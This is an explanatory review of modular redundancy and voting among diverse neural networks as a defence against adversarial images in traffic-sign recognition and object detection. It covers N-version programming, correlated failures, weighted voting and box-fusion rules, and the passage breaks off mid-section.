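# Dual and triple modular redundancy with diverse models as a defence against adversarial inputs in safety-critical object detection

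## How redundancy, object detection and adversarial inputs work

Modular redundancy means running two or more copies of a critical component and comparing their outputs, so that one faulty copy cannot alone determine what the machine does. Aircraft, railway signals and spacecraft rely on it. An object detector is a computer vision model, now nearly always a neural network, that finds things such as pedestrians or road signs in an image and marks where each one is. Detectors make ordinary mistakes, and they can also be fooled by adversarial inputs, which are images or scenes deliberately altered to make a model err. Researchers have therefore tried to apply redundancy to detection, using either deliberately different networks or one network that processes several altered copies of the image. The protection depends above all on how often the redundant outputs are wrong for the same input, an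 issue software engineers were already debating in the 1980s.

### Two channels, three channels and the voter

Each redundant path from image to detections is a channel, and it may have its own model, its own input or both. Dual modular redundancy (DMR) compares the outputs of two channels. A difference reveals an error but not which channel made it. When a redundant system gives no output because its channels disagree, engineers call it abstention. Abstention depends on a safe fallback, so DMR suits machines that have one. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) describes the flight control computers of the Airbus A320, in which a control lane and a monitor lane run differently designed programs on the same inputs. Any divergence cuts that computer off from the control surfaces, and another computer takes over. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence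 in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the example of Swedish State Railways, which ran dual programs around Gothenburg that switched the signals to red whenever their results differed.

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) uses three channels and a voter, the component that combines their outputs. If one channel is wrong, the two correct ones outvote it and the system keeps working normally. The signalling system at Rome's Termini station uses this design. Separate teams wrote the software for its three sections in different programming languages, and a hardware device excludes any section that disagrees with the majority.

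The voter is a single point of failure. If it works with probability 0.999, the whole system cannot work with a higher probability, however good the channels are. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) addresses this by triplicating the voters as well. Most systems use one voter, because a circuit that takes the majority of three bits is far simpler than the modules it votes on. A voter for object detectors is harder to build because it has to decide whether two boxes of slightly different size mark the same pedestrian. Its rule for merging boxes can also introduce new errors.

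How much does a third channel buy? Let p be the probability that one channel gives a wrong output on a given image. Suppose that the voter never fails and that the channels fail independently, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The vote goes wrong if exactly two channels err, which can happen in three ways with probability p²(1 − p) each, or if all three err, with probability p³. The failure probability F of the system is then

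F = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

Lyons and Vanderkulk derived the same expression in terms of reliability. For p = 0.05 it gives 0.0075 − 0.00025 = 0.00725, about a seventh of the single channel's failure rate, and the relative gain grows as p shrinks.

Voting makes errors less likely only when p, the chance that a single channel errs, is below one half. Above that, F, the chance that the vote is wrong, exceeds p. Lyons and Vanderkulk warned that redundancy does little for an unreliable system and can even harm it. If each channel errs with probability 0.6 on an attacked image, the formula gives F = 1.08 − 0.432 = 0.648, so the vote of three is wrong more often than one channel alone. Comparing two channels works better in this case, because both err with probability 0.36, and in another 48 percent of cases exactly one errs and the disagreement reveals the error. The drawback is that two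 channels with p = 0.05 disagree on 9.5 percent of ordinary images.

All of these figures assume that the channels fail independently. At the opposite extreme, the three channels fail on exactly the same images, so F = p and the system still fails on 5 percent of images while using three times the computation. Two channels that always make the same mistake never disagree, so comparing them detects no errors. Models of partial dependence use a parameter to represent cases between these extremes.

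### Programs written apart that fail together

Identical copies protect against wear, because parts wear out separately, but not against a design mistake, which every copy contains. In the late 1970s, the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming to address this problem in software. N teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a voter takes the majority of the outputs. The approach's fundamental conjecture, as Avizienis called it, was that separate efforts would rarely lead to the same error at the same point. Some practitioners went further and calculated reliability on the testable assumption that the versions failed independently.

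Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently, using 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that read simulated radar echoes, evaluated fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 output values per run with those of a carefully checked reference program.

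Six of the programs never failed, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and the worst was correct on 99 percent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

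About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought such faults were shared probably because some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same mistakes. Common schooling does not explain it, since the shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

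*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models mathematically why programs written in complete isolation can still fail together. It assigns each input a difficulty, which is the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. If one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail too. In this model, failures are independent only if all inputs are equally difficult. If p is the average probability that a single program fails, the probability that two programs fail together is p² plus the variance of the difficulty.

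A vote of three can be less reliable than a single channel when the channels tend to fail on the same images. Suppose one image in twelve is hard, each channel errs on a hard image with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and no channel errs on the rest. Each channel then has an average failure rate of 0.05, the same as before. The vote fails on 0.648 of the hard images, or 0.054 of all images, which is slightly worse than a single channel. The formula that assumes independence across all images gives 0.00725. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar case, in which 60 percent of versions fail on some inputs and adding more versions makes the system worse.

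Diversity still reduces failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a vote of three, a seventeenfold improvement, though independent failures would have given a rate of roughly 0.0000015. Avizienis and several of his former students had blamed the lack of independence on a casual programming process. Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA study of 20 programs, written under a stricter method and with one of the critics on the team, had reached the same conclusion.

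One critic in that dispute argued that a majority of versions can be wrong without doing harm if they are wrong in different ways, because the voter then finds no majority and gives no answer. Knight and Leveson held that a system has failed if it gives no answer when someone needs one. For a detector, which view is right depends on what the system falls back on when the voter gives no answer.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a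 trio, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

The average somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the single-version failures, and any two better programs outvote it. Voting removed the less common errors, but many of the programs computed the wrong circle around three points, so the 5,452 trios that did fail each failed on about 416 inputs, nearly always the same ones.

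It is less clear whether designers can do better by deliberately making versions different. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that using different development methods lowers the chance of joint failure, in theory even below what it would be if versions failed independently. Designers who use model diversity, running different networks on the same image, hope for this effect. But when Ron and colleagues varied the agent, the model and the language, they found shared faults across all three. In *Modeling software design diversity*, a review of the field, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded that diversity brings some gain, but that versions cannot be assumed to fail independently and the real degree of dependence is hard to measure.

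### What a detector outputs

A detector returns a list of objects, unlike the students' programs, which returned bits that either match or do not. For each object, it gives a box, a class such as "car" and a confidence score for the class. The box is usually given as the coordinates of a corner or the centre, with a height and a width. Some designs add a separate score for whether the box contains any object. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then refine and classify them. Newer detectors such as DETR use the transformer architecture.

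Most detectors produce many overlapping boxes for the same object and need non-maximum suppression to remove the duplicates. For each class, this procedure keeps the box with the highest confidence, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The DETR detector does not use non-maximum suppression.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two squares of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Researchers also use it to evaluate detectors, counting a detection as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

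Average precision summarises in one number what share of a detector's reported boxes is correct as the detector lowers its confidence threshold and finds more of the real objects. Mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 1, averages that number over classes, IoU thresholds or both. Definitions differ, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (2024), so two mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. On images that nobody has tampered with, mAP measures clean accuracy, and a defence that lowers it makes the detector less accurate even if no attacker ever appears.

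mAP is not the p of the redundancy formula. A detector with an mAP of 0.6 does not fail on 40 percent of images. To apply the formula, an engineer must first decide what counts as a failure on a single image, for instance that the channel misses a pedestrian in the car's path, and then count how often it happens.

### Adversarial inputs and the people behind them

An adversarial input to a detector is an image x plus a change δ chosen to make the detector's output wrong. Attacks differ in how they limit δ. A whole-image perturbation can change every pixel, but so slightly that a person sees nothing odd. In its digital form, it requires access to the image on its way from the camera to the model. An adversarial patch is confined to a small area but can change the pixels there by any amount. People can see it, and an attacker can print it on a sticker, a poster or a piece of clothing. One patch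 can also be used in many scenes, at various sizes and positions, which according to *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) makes patches a natural fit for physical attacks.

An attack can make a detector miss an object, report one that is not there, give a real object the wrong class, or shift and shrink its box. Nguyen and colleagues also include attacks on speed, which flood non-maximum suppression with false candidates so that the detector responds too late.

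Missed objects defeat a majority vote more easily than false detections do. If two channels both miss a pedestrian, they agree automatically, because there is only one way to report nothing. False detections from two channels form a majority only if their boxes overlap enough and have the same class. An adversarial patch can still cause this if it draws both false boxes to its own location.

An attacker's knowledge of the network matters as much as their goal. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, perhaps the architecture. A black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals, and either submits images and observes the boxes and scores it returns, or prepares the attack on a substitute model.

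An attacker who has every weight of one channel may still not know about the defence, including that two other channels exist. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind, so it is harder to stop than an attack by someone unaware of the defence. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the defence flags objects that seldom appear together, so the attacker picks false labels for objects that normally appear together.

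Attacks on unseen models depend on transfer, which occurs when an input made against one model also fools another. Attacks can transfer to a model with different training data, image resolution, backbone (the part of the network that extracts visual features) or overall design. Nguyen and colleagues observe that transfer between different designs is hard to achieve because differently trained models may rely on different features. Recent measurements are consistent with this. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), perturbations transferred more readily between models with the same backbone architecture. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches transferred best within a detector family and unevenly beyond it. Attackers can also try to improve transfer by optimising a patch against several detectors at once to find weaknesses the detectors share, as Xue and Li did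 in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### One cause, several channels

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several channels fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. An adversarial input could also be such a cause. If the channels share a camera, the altered scene reaches all of them at once. Their networks have learned the same task, often from the same public image collections and with the same backbones, and may depend on the same visual cues.

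Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed pattern of use, so difficult inputs turn up only as often as they occur in that pattern. An attacker instead searches for difficult inputs deliberately. A low rate of joint failure across millions of ordinary driving scenes therefore gives little assurance about a scene that an attacker has prepared, where each channel may err with probability 0.6 or more.

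Designers have two ways to try to stop an adversarial input from fooling several channels at once. Model diversity is meant to reduce the cues that the channels share. Input diversity gives the channels different images of the same scene, either from separate cameras or by applying a transformation, such as noise or compression, that should not change the correct answer. Powell and colleagues describe an earlier form of this in ordinary software, called data diversity, which slightly changes a program's input so that the rare conditions that trigger a fault no longer hold. Whether either measure works against a given attack has to be tested, and depends largely on transfer, meaning whether an input that fools one channel also fools others. TMR masks the error if only one of three channels is fooled, but the wrong answer wins the vote if two are fooled in the same way.

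## Three traffic-sign classifiers and a weighted vote

Voting is simplest when each channel returns one label for the whole image. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) attacked a system of this kind, in which three neural networks classify traffic signs. Each image shows one sign, so the voter doesn't have to merge bounding boxes as it would in object detection.

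The three channels are AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, convolutional image-recognition networks from 2012, 2014 and 2019. Gao and colleagues trained all three on the same images from GTSRB, a German collection with 43 classes of sign, so the models differ almost only in their architecture. The researchers split the 12,630 test images in half, set the voting weights on one half and measured the results on the other.

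### Hard, soft and weighted votes

A hard vote uses only the class that each model picks, while a soft vote uses the probabilities that each model assigns to all the classes. Let hᵢⱼ be 1 if model i picks class j and 0 otherwise, let gᵢⱼ be the probability that model i assigns to class j, and let wᵢ be the weight of model i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. With T models, the rules are:

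| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Majority | the class j for which Σᵢ hᵢⱼ > T/2, or nothing if there is none |
| Weighted | the class j with the largest Σᵢ wᵢhᵢⱼ |
| Soft | the class j with the largest Σᵢ gᵢⱼ |
| Weighted soft | the class j with the largest Σᵢ wᵢgᵢⱼ |

Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 to "speed limit 60" and 0.1 to "speed limit 80", while the other two each give 0.45 and 0.55. The hard vote is 80, by two to one, but the soft vote is 60, by 1.8 to 1.2, because one confident model outweighs two less confident ones. Soft voting helps only if confident models tend to be right, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they are not always.

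A majority vote of three gives no output when all three models pick different classes, but in their experiments Gao and colleagues used AlexNet's output in those cases. AlexNet is the least accurate of the three, and this choice strongly affects the results.

### Weights from a failure analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis is an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and ranks them by probability and severity. Gao and colleagues listed eight, including a blocked camera and adversarial inputs, but their calculation covers only cases where the system mistakes one class of sign for another. They graded every possible confusion by severity. Level 2 confusions, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, can lead to a serious accident and score 10 points. Level 1 confusions have minor effects and score 1 point. Level 0 confusions, such as confusing a pedestrian crossing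 with a school crossing, are harmless and score 0 points.

A model's risk score r is its average number of points per test image, and its safety score is 1/(1 + r). On 6,315 clean images, EfficientNetB0 made 16 errors of level 2 and 25 of level 1. Its risk score is therefore (160 + 25)/6,315 = 0.0293, and its safety score is 0.9715. The weights are inversely proportional to risk:

wᵢ = (1/rᵢ) / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃)

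This gave AlexNet a weight of 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573.

The risk scores depend on how errors are graded, and the grading is sometimes hard to defend. *Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2024) gives the full table of severity levels for an earlier test without attacks. The table puts classifying a stop sign as "go straight" at level 0, so an error that could send a car through a junction without stopping adds nothing to the risk score.

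### A weight above one half

If one model has more than half of the total weight, the weighted hard vote always returns that model's prediction. The class it picks receives at least the model's own weight, w₁, and every other class receives at most 1 − w₁, which is less. EfficientNetB0 has a weight of 0.573, so AlexNet and VGG16 still run on every image but cannot change the output. The system is therefore no longer redundant, and an attacker has to fool only EfficientNetB0.

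This explains why, in the clean results, the weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 alone have the same accuracy (98.16 percent), safety score and numbers of level-2 and level-1 errors. Gao and colleagues drew a new split of the test images for the attack experiments and did not print new weights, but the match on all four figures suggests that EfficientNetB0 still had more than half of the total weight. For the earlier split, they report accuracies of 97.13 percent for the weighted vote and 98.13 percent for EfficientNetB0. These should be equal when EfficientNetB0 has a weight of 0.573, so 97.13 is probably a misprint, although the 2024 paper has it too.

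If the other two models are equally risky, the weight formula gives the best model more than half of the weight whenever its risk is less than half of theirs.

Under weighted soft voting, AlexNet and VGG16 can change the result only when EfficientNetB0 is unsure. If an attack makes EfficientNetB0 prefer a wrong class, the other two models can restore the correct one only if EfficientNetB0's probabilities for the two classes differ by less than 0.427/0.573, or about 0.75. If the gap is wider, fooling EfficientNetB0 alone is enough to make the ensemble misclassify the sign.

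When no weight exceeds one half, any two of the three models outweigh the third. The weighted hard vote is then an ordinary majority vote, except that the model with the largest weight decides when all three disagree. Gao and colleagues also tested a vote of this kind, with weights of 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419 suggested by the language model GPT-4o. A hard vote with these weights differs from their majority vote only when all three models disagree, in which case it uses EfficientNetB0's answer instead of AlexNet's.

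### Accuracy under attack

Gao and colleagues used two whole-image attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the pixels in one step, in the direction that increases a model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps (ten here) and is much stronger. Both keep every pixel within a distance ε of its original value, with ε set to 0.03 or 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

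FGSM did little damage. No single model lost more than 2.2 percentage points on GTSRB, and no vote lost more than 0.4. PGD had a much larger effect:

| Model or vote | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, ε = 0.03 (%) | PGD, ε = 0.05 (%) | Level-2 errors, clean | Level-2 errors, PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28 | 46.90 | 41.62 | 33 | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.34 | 56.77 | 51.29 | 20 | 195 |
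| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16 | 55.47 | 51.12 | 16 | 118 |
| Majority | 97.89 | 61.74 | 61.69 | 16 | 338 |
| Weighted | 98.16 | 60.74 | 60.86 | 16 | 62 |
| Soft | 98.34 | 61.85 | 61.87 | 15 | 66 |
| Weighted soft | 98.35 | 62.20 | 62.17 | 14 | 48 |
| Weighted, GPT-4o's weights | 98.29 | 60.90 | 60.93 | 14 | 63 |

Even without an attack, the majority vote is less accurate than EfficientNetB0 alone. *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) shows when this happens. If the vote is wrong whenever two models are wrong, it beats the best model only if that model is wrong alone more often than the other two are both wrong while it is right. In Machida's test on handwritten digits, a majority vote of three models scored 98.07 percent, below both the best model's 98.91 percent and the 99.85 percent predicted by the formula that assumes independent failures.

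Gao and colleagues conclude that their system has "markedly enhanced robustness" compared with a single model, but that model is AlexNet, the weakest of the three. Weighted soft voting beats AlexNet by 15.3 points under PGD at ε = 0.03, but it beats VGG16 by only 5.4. All the voting methods lose 36 or 37 points from their clean accuracy, and the best still misclassifies more than a third of the signs.

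Even 5.4 points may overstate the gain. If EfficientNetB0 has more than half the weight, the weighted hard vote must match it under attack as well, yet the vote scores 60.74 percent and EfficientNetB0 scores 55.47. The most likely explanation is that Gao and colleagues tested the votes and the single models on different attacked images. In that case, EfficientNetB0's accuracy on the images used for the votes is 60.74 percent. Weighted soft voting adds about 1.5 points, and the majority rule with EfficientNetB0 as the fallback adds 0.16.

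Severe errors fell from 338 under majority voting to 48 under weighted soft voting, but the hard vote with GPT-4o's weights made only 63. If those weights carried over to the new split, 275 of the 290 errors avoided come from no longer using AlexNet's answer when all three models disagree. A voter that abstained on those images would also have avoided these errors, but would have left the car without an answer.

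Machida recommended using several models in roughly this way, to detect errors by their disagreement. But models can also disagree when there is no attack. On a Belgian traffic-sign collection, at least one of Machida's three neural networks was right on 97.46 percent of the images, but all three were right on only 87.26 percent, so they disagreed on at least one image in ten.

Gao and colleagues repeated the attacks on ArTS, a collection of Arabic traffic signs, where the models held up better. Under PGD at ε = 0.03, weighted soft voting reached 93.07 percent accuracy, slightly above the 92.14 percent of EfficientNetB0, the best single model. The plain majority vote was less accurate than EfficientNetB0, at 90.98 percent. Weighted soft voting also made only 15 severe errors, compared with 26 for VGG16 and 40 for EfficientNetB0.

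Making the networks more diverse would not have helped much on GTSRB. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if models fail independently, an attack's chance of defeating their majority vote falls exponentially as the number of models grows. But voting helps only when the models are usually right, and PGD raised the error rates of the three networks to 53, 43 and 45 percent. Even if they failed independently, two or more would be wrong on 45 percent of the images, which is no better than VGG16 alone.

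The obvious alternative is to make each network more robust. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) tested single traffic-sign networks trained on attacked images. One scored 98.72 percent on clean signs. Under a 20-step attack, its score fell from 96.68 percent at the weakest setting to 28.13 percent at the strongest. The test conditions differ too much to compare these results directly with those of Gao and colleagues, who included no such network among their baselines. They also did not report running times, so although all three of their networks process every image, it is unknown how much running time this adds over a single network.

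### An attack with no stated target

Gao and colleagues do not say which model or models they attacked to make the adversarial images. If they attacked only one, the other two channels received only images made to fool a different model, and part of the apparent robustness comes from attacks transferring imperfectly between models.

AlexNet's results are identical in the single-model tests and the voting tests, while EfficientNetB0's apparently are not. This would make sense if each model first classified images made against itself, and the voting tests then used the images made against AlexNet. The attack would then have targeted the channel with the smallest weight. However, the majority vote is slightly more accurate with AlexNet as the fallback than with EfficientNetB0, which is odd if AlexNet was the model under attack.

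Other papers do name the models they attack. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) specifies that its test patches target the undefended model. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) made all their attacks against two fixed networks. On GTSRB, their printed patches cut the accuracy of four other networks, two convolutional and two transformer-based, from at least 96 percent to between 50 and 67 percent, so a different architecture was not enough to protect any of them.

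The attack on the votes also appears to have been weaker than it could have been. Raising ε from 0.03 to 0.05 gives an attacker more freedom, yet the majority vote lost only 0.05 points and the weighted vote gained 0.12. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats this pattern as a warning that the attack is not working properly. Transfer alone does not explain the pattern, because in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) success against an unseen model also rose with the size of the change. In the same 2017 experiments, iterative attacks on a known network soon succeeded every time, whereas Gao and colleagues' networks were still correct about half the time under PGD.

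The FGSM results are also surprisingly mild. *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (2017) describes accuracy on GTSRB falling exponentially as the FGSM perturbation grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends measuring accuracy across a range of attack sizes, which would show whether the votes' accuracy levels off at around 60 percent.

Nothing in the experiments suggests that the attacks were designed to defeat the vote. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a test should assume an attacker who knows the defence, and that a test without adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility". An adaptive attack is plausible here because weighted soft voting combines the three networks into one function with a gradient, so an attacker who knows the networks and their weights can attack the whole system as a single network.

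Attacks designed without regard to the vote can also defeat it. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, transferred attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time against hard voting and 55 percent against soft voting.

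## Merging boxes from several detectors in a driving simulator

Before object detectors can vote, the voter must match the boxes in their lists that refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of merging such lists, using images from the open-source driving simulator CARLA. None of the images contain an attack, but the merging rules they compared also determine how many channels an attacker has to fool.

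### Matching boxes across channels

Nagao and Machida use a procedure from *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection* (Casado-García and Heras, 2020). It puts the boxes from all channels into one list and groups boxes of the same class with an IoU above 0.5. A voting rule decides which groups to keep, and non-maximum suppression then reduces each remaining group to its most confident box.

Suppose three channels, A, B and C, process an image of a street with one car and one pedestrian. They return these boxes, with coordinates in pixels from the top left corner:

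| Channel | Class | Left | Top | Right | Bottom | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | car | 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 0.9 |
| A | pedestrian | 400 | 100 | 440 | 200 | 0.9 |
| B | car | 110 | 100 | 310 | 200 | 0.8 |
| C | car | 100 | 110 | 300 | 210 | 0.7 |
| C | pedestrian | 410 | 100 | 450 | 200 | 0.6 |
| C | stop sign | 500 | 50 | 540 | 90 | 0.6 |

B has missed the pedestrian, and C has reported a stop sign that does not exist. The three car boxes have IoUs between 0.75 and 0.90 and form one group. The two pedestrian boxes have an IoU of 0.6 and form another.

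Small objects are harder to match. If C had placed the pedestrian 20 pixels too far to the right instead of 10, the IoU would be one third, and the voter would treat the two boxes as different people. A 20-pixel shift of the much wider car still leaves an IoU of 0.82. In *Complementary object detection*, Boschmann, Bakhshande and Söffker (2023) merged four detectors that use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Merging raised mAP over the best single detector by 3.0 percentage points for cars but by only 0.1 for pedestrians, probably because their smaller boxes are harder to match.

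The IoU between two detectors' boxes can be close to the threshold even when both detectors are confident and the object is large. Chow and Liu (2021) published an example with the code for *Robust Object Detection Fusion Against Deception* in which three detectors find the same train with confidences of at least 0.98, but the boxes from Faster R-CNN and SSD have an IoU of only 0.57.

Boxes in a group must also share a class, so a channel that labels the car a truck starts a new group. *Risk-aware Real-time Object Detection* (Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson, 2022) instead groups boxes by overlap alone, averages their coordinates and chooses the class by a weighted vote. The other channels can then outvote one that finds the car but misclassifies it.

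### Three voting rules and weighted boxes fusion

The affirmative rule keeps every group, so in the street scene it outputs the car, the pedestrian and the false stop sign. The consensus rule keeps groups with boxes from a majority of channels, which leaves the car and the pedestrian. The unanimous rule requires a box from every channel and outputs only the car.

Which rule is most accurate depends on the kind of mistakes the channels make. Casado-García and Heras tested all three rules on microscope images of leaves containing 17,839 pores, with one YOLO model and nine transformations of each image. The model alone produced 2,341 false boxes and missed 1,239 pores. The affirmative rule cut misses to 836 but raised false boxes to 3,600, while the unanimous rule cut false boxes to 589 but missed 5,567 pores. Consensus gave the best balance, with 1,551 false boxes and 1,330 misses.

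On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the detectors reported few false boxes but missed different objects. The affirmative rule raised mAP from 0.698 for the best single detector to 0.775 for the best three combined. Consensus reached 0.71 and unanimity 0.61.

Weighted boxes fusion, from Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), in *Weighted boxes fusion*, averages the boxes in a group instead of choosing one. It goes through all boxes in order of confidence and adds each to a group if its IoU with the group's current average is above a threshold, typically 0.55. For a group of T boxes from N channels, where box i has confidence cᵢ and left edge xᵢ, the merged left edge x and confidence C are

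x = Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ cᵢ

C = (Σᵢ cᵢ / T) × min(T, N) / N

The other three edges are calculated with the same weighted average as x. For the pedestrian, the merged left edge is (0.9 × 400 + 0.6 × 410)/1.5 = 404. The average confidence is 0.75, but only two of three channels found the pedestrian, so C is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. For the car, C equals the average confidence of 0.8, while for the stop sign it drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

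The method keeps every group, so the result depends on the confidence threshold the system applies afterwards. In this scene, a threshold of 0.4 gives the same objects as consensus, 0.1 the same as the affirmative rule and 0.6 the same as unanimity. If one of the three channels is fooled and contributes only one box for a nonexistent object, that object's confidence cannot exceed one third.

Averaging also limits how far one channel can move a box. Suppose A and B each place the car correctly with confidence 0.6, while an attack makes C place it 50 pixels too far to the right with confidence 1.0. All three boxes still match. Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, which is off by 50 pixels, whereas weighted boxes fusion produces a box that is off by about 23.

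### Hiding objects and inventing them

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) showed that printed material can make YOLO v2 miss objects (*hiding attacks*) or make false detections (*appearing attacks*). Its posters and stickers could hide an object from up to 30 feet away.

Suppose a voter keeps an object if at least k of N channels report it, and every channel is right when nobody attacks it. An attacker must then fool N − k + 1 channels to hide an object, or fool k channels and make their false boxes match to invent one. The two numbers add up to N + 1, so for a given N, changing k to make hiding harder makes inventing easier.

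| Channels | Boxes required | Channels to fool to hide an object | Channels to fool to invent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If a hiding attack fools each of three channels with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it defeats the affirmative rule 21.6 percent of the time, consensus 64.8 percent and unanimity 93.6 percent. An appearing attack with the same success rate per channel defeats the affirmative rule 93.6 percent of the time, but consensus at most 64.8 percent and unanimity at most 21.6 percent, because under those two rules the false boxes must also match. When an attack transfers well between channels, its success rates against the three rules differ less, and if it always fools all three channels in the same way, the choice of rule does not matter.

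Two definitions of "consensus" can give different results when the number of channels is even. Casado-García and Heras require more than half of the channels, while Nagao and Machida require at least half. With two channels, the first definition requires both, which is the unanimous rule, and the second requires only one, which is the affirmative rule. An attacker who controls one channel can therefore hide objects from a system that uses the first definition and invent them in a system that uses the second, even though both systems could be described as using consensus.

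Casado-García and Heras also count the boxes in a group without checking which channel each came from. If one fooled channel reports a nonexistent object three times with overlapping boxes, a literal implementation counts three votes. Non-maximum suppression usually removes such duplicates before the vote, but DETR doesn't use it. Solovyev and colleagues note that a group can contain more boxes than there are models, so their method may have the same weakness. Boschmann and colleagues avoid it by matching boxes one to one between detectors, so each group has at most one box from each detector.

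Some cars already apply a form of the affirmative rule over time. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested hiding attacks on four commercial car models and found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. A hiding attack must therefore succeed whenever the system could detect the sign, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, although some attacks on particular functions worked every time. When Wang and colleagues took sign memory into account, the success rates of some published attacks fell from about 50–90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

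### Cov_OD and Cer_OD

A merged system's mAP depends on both the channels and the voting rule, so a low score does not reveal which of them is at fault. Nagao and Machida therefore propose two measures that use the channels' outputs before any vote. For each image, let O be the set of all real objects together with all false boxes that any channel reports. Let Eᵢ be the members of O that channel i gets wrong, either by missing a real object or by reporting a false box. Averaged over all images,

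Cov_OD = 1 − mean of |E₁ ∩ … ∩ E_N| / |O|

Cer_OD = 1 − mean of |E₁ ∪ … ∪ E_N| / |O|

Cov_OD, the coverage of errors, is the share of O that at least one channel gets right. Cer_OD, the certainty of accurate prediction, is the share that every channel gets right. An image in which O is empty counts as fully correct.

Nagao and Machida illustrate the measures with two channels and an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both channels find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. Machida's earlier measures for classifiers would both be zero, because they count the whole image as an error if a channel makes any mistake in it.

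The two measures set limits on what a vote can achieve:

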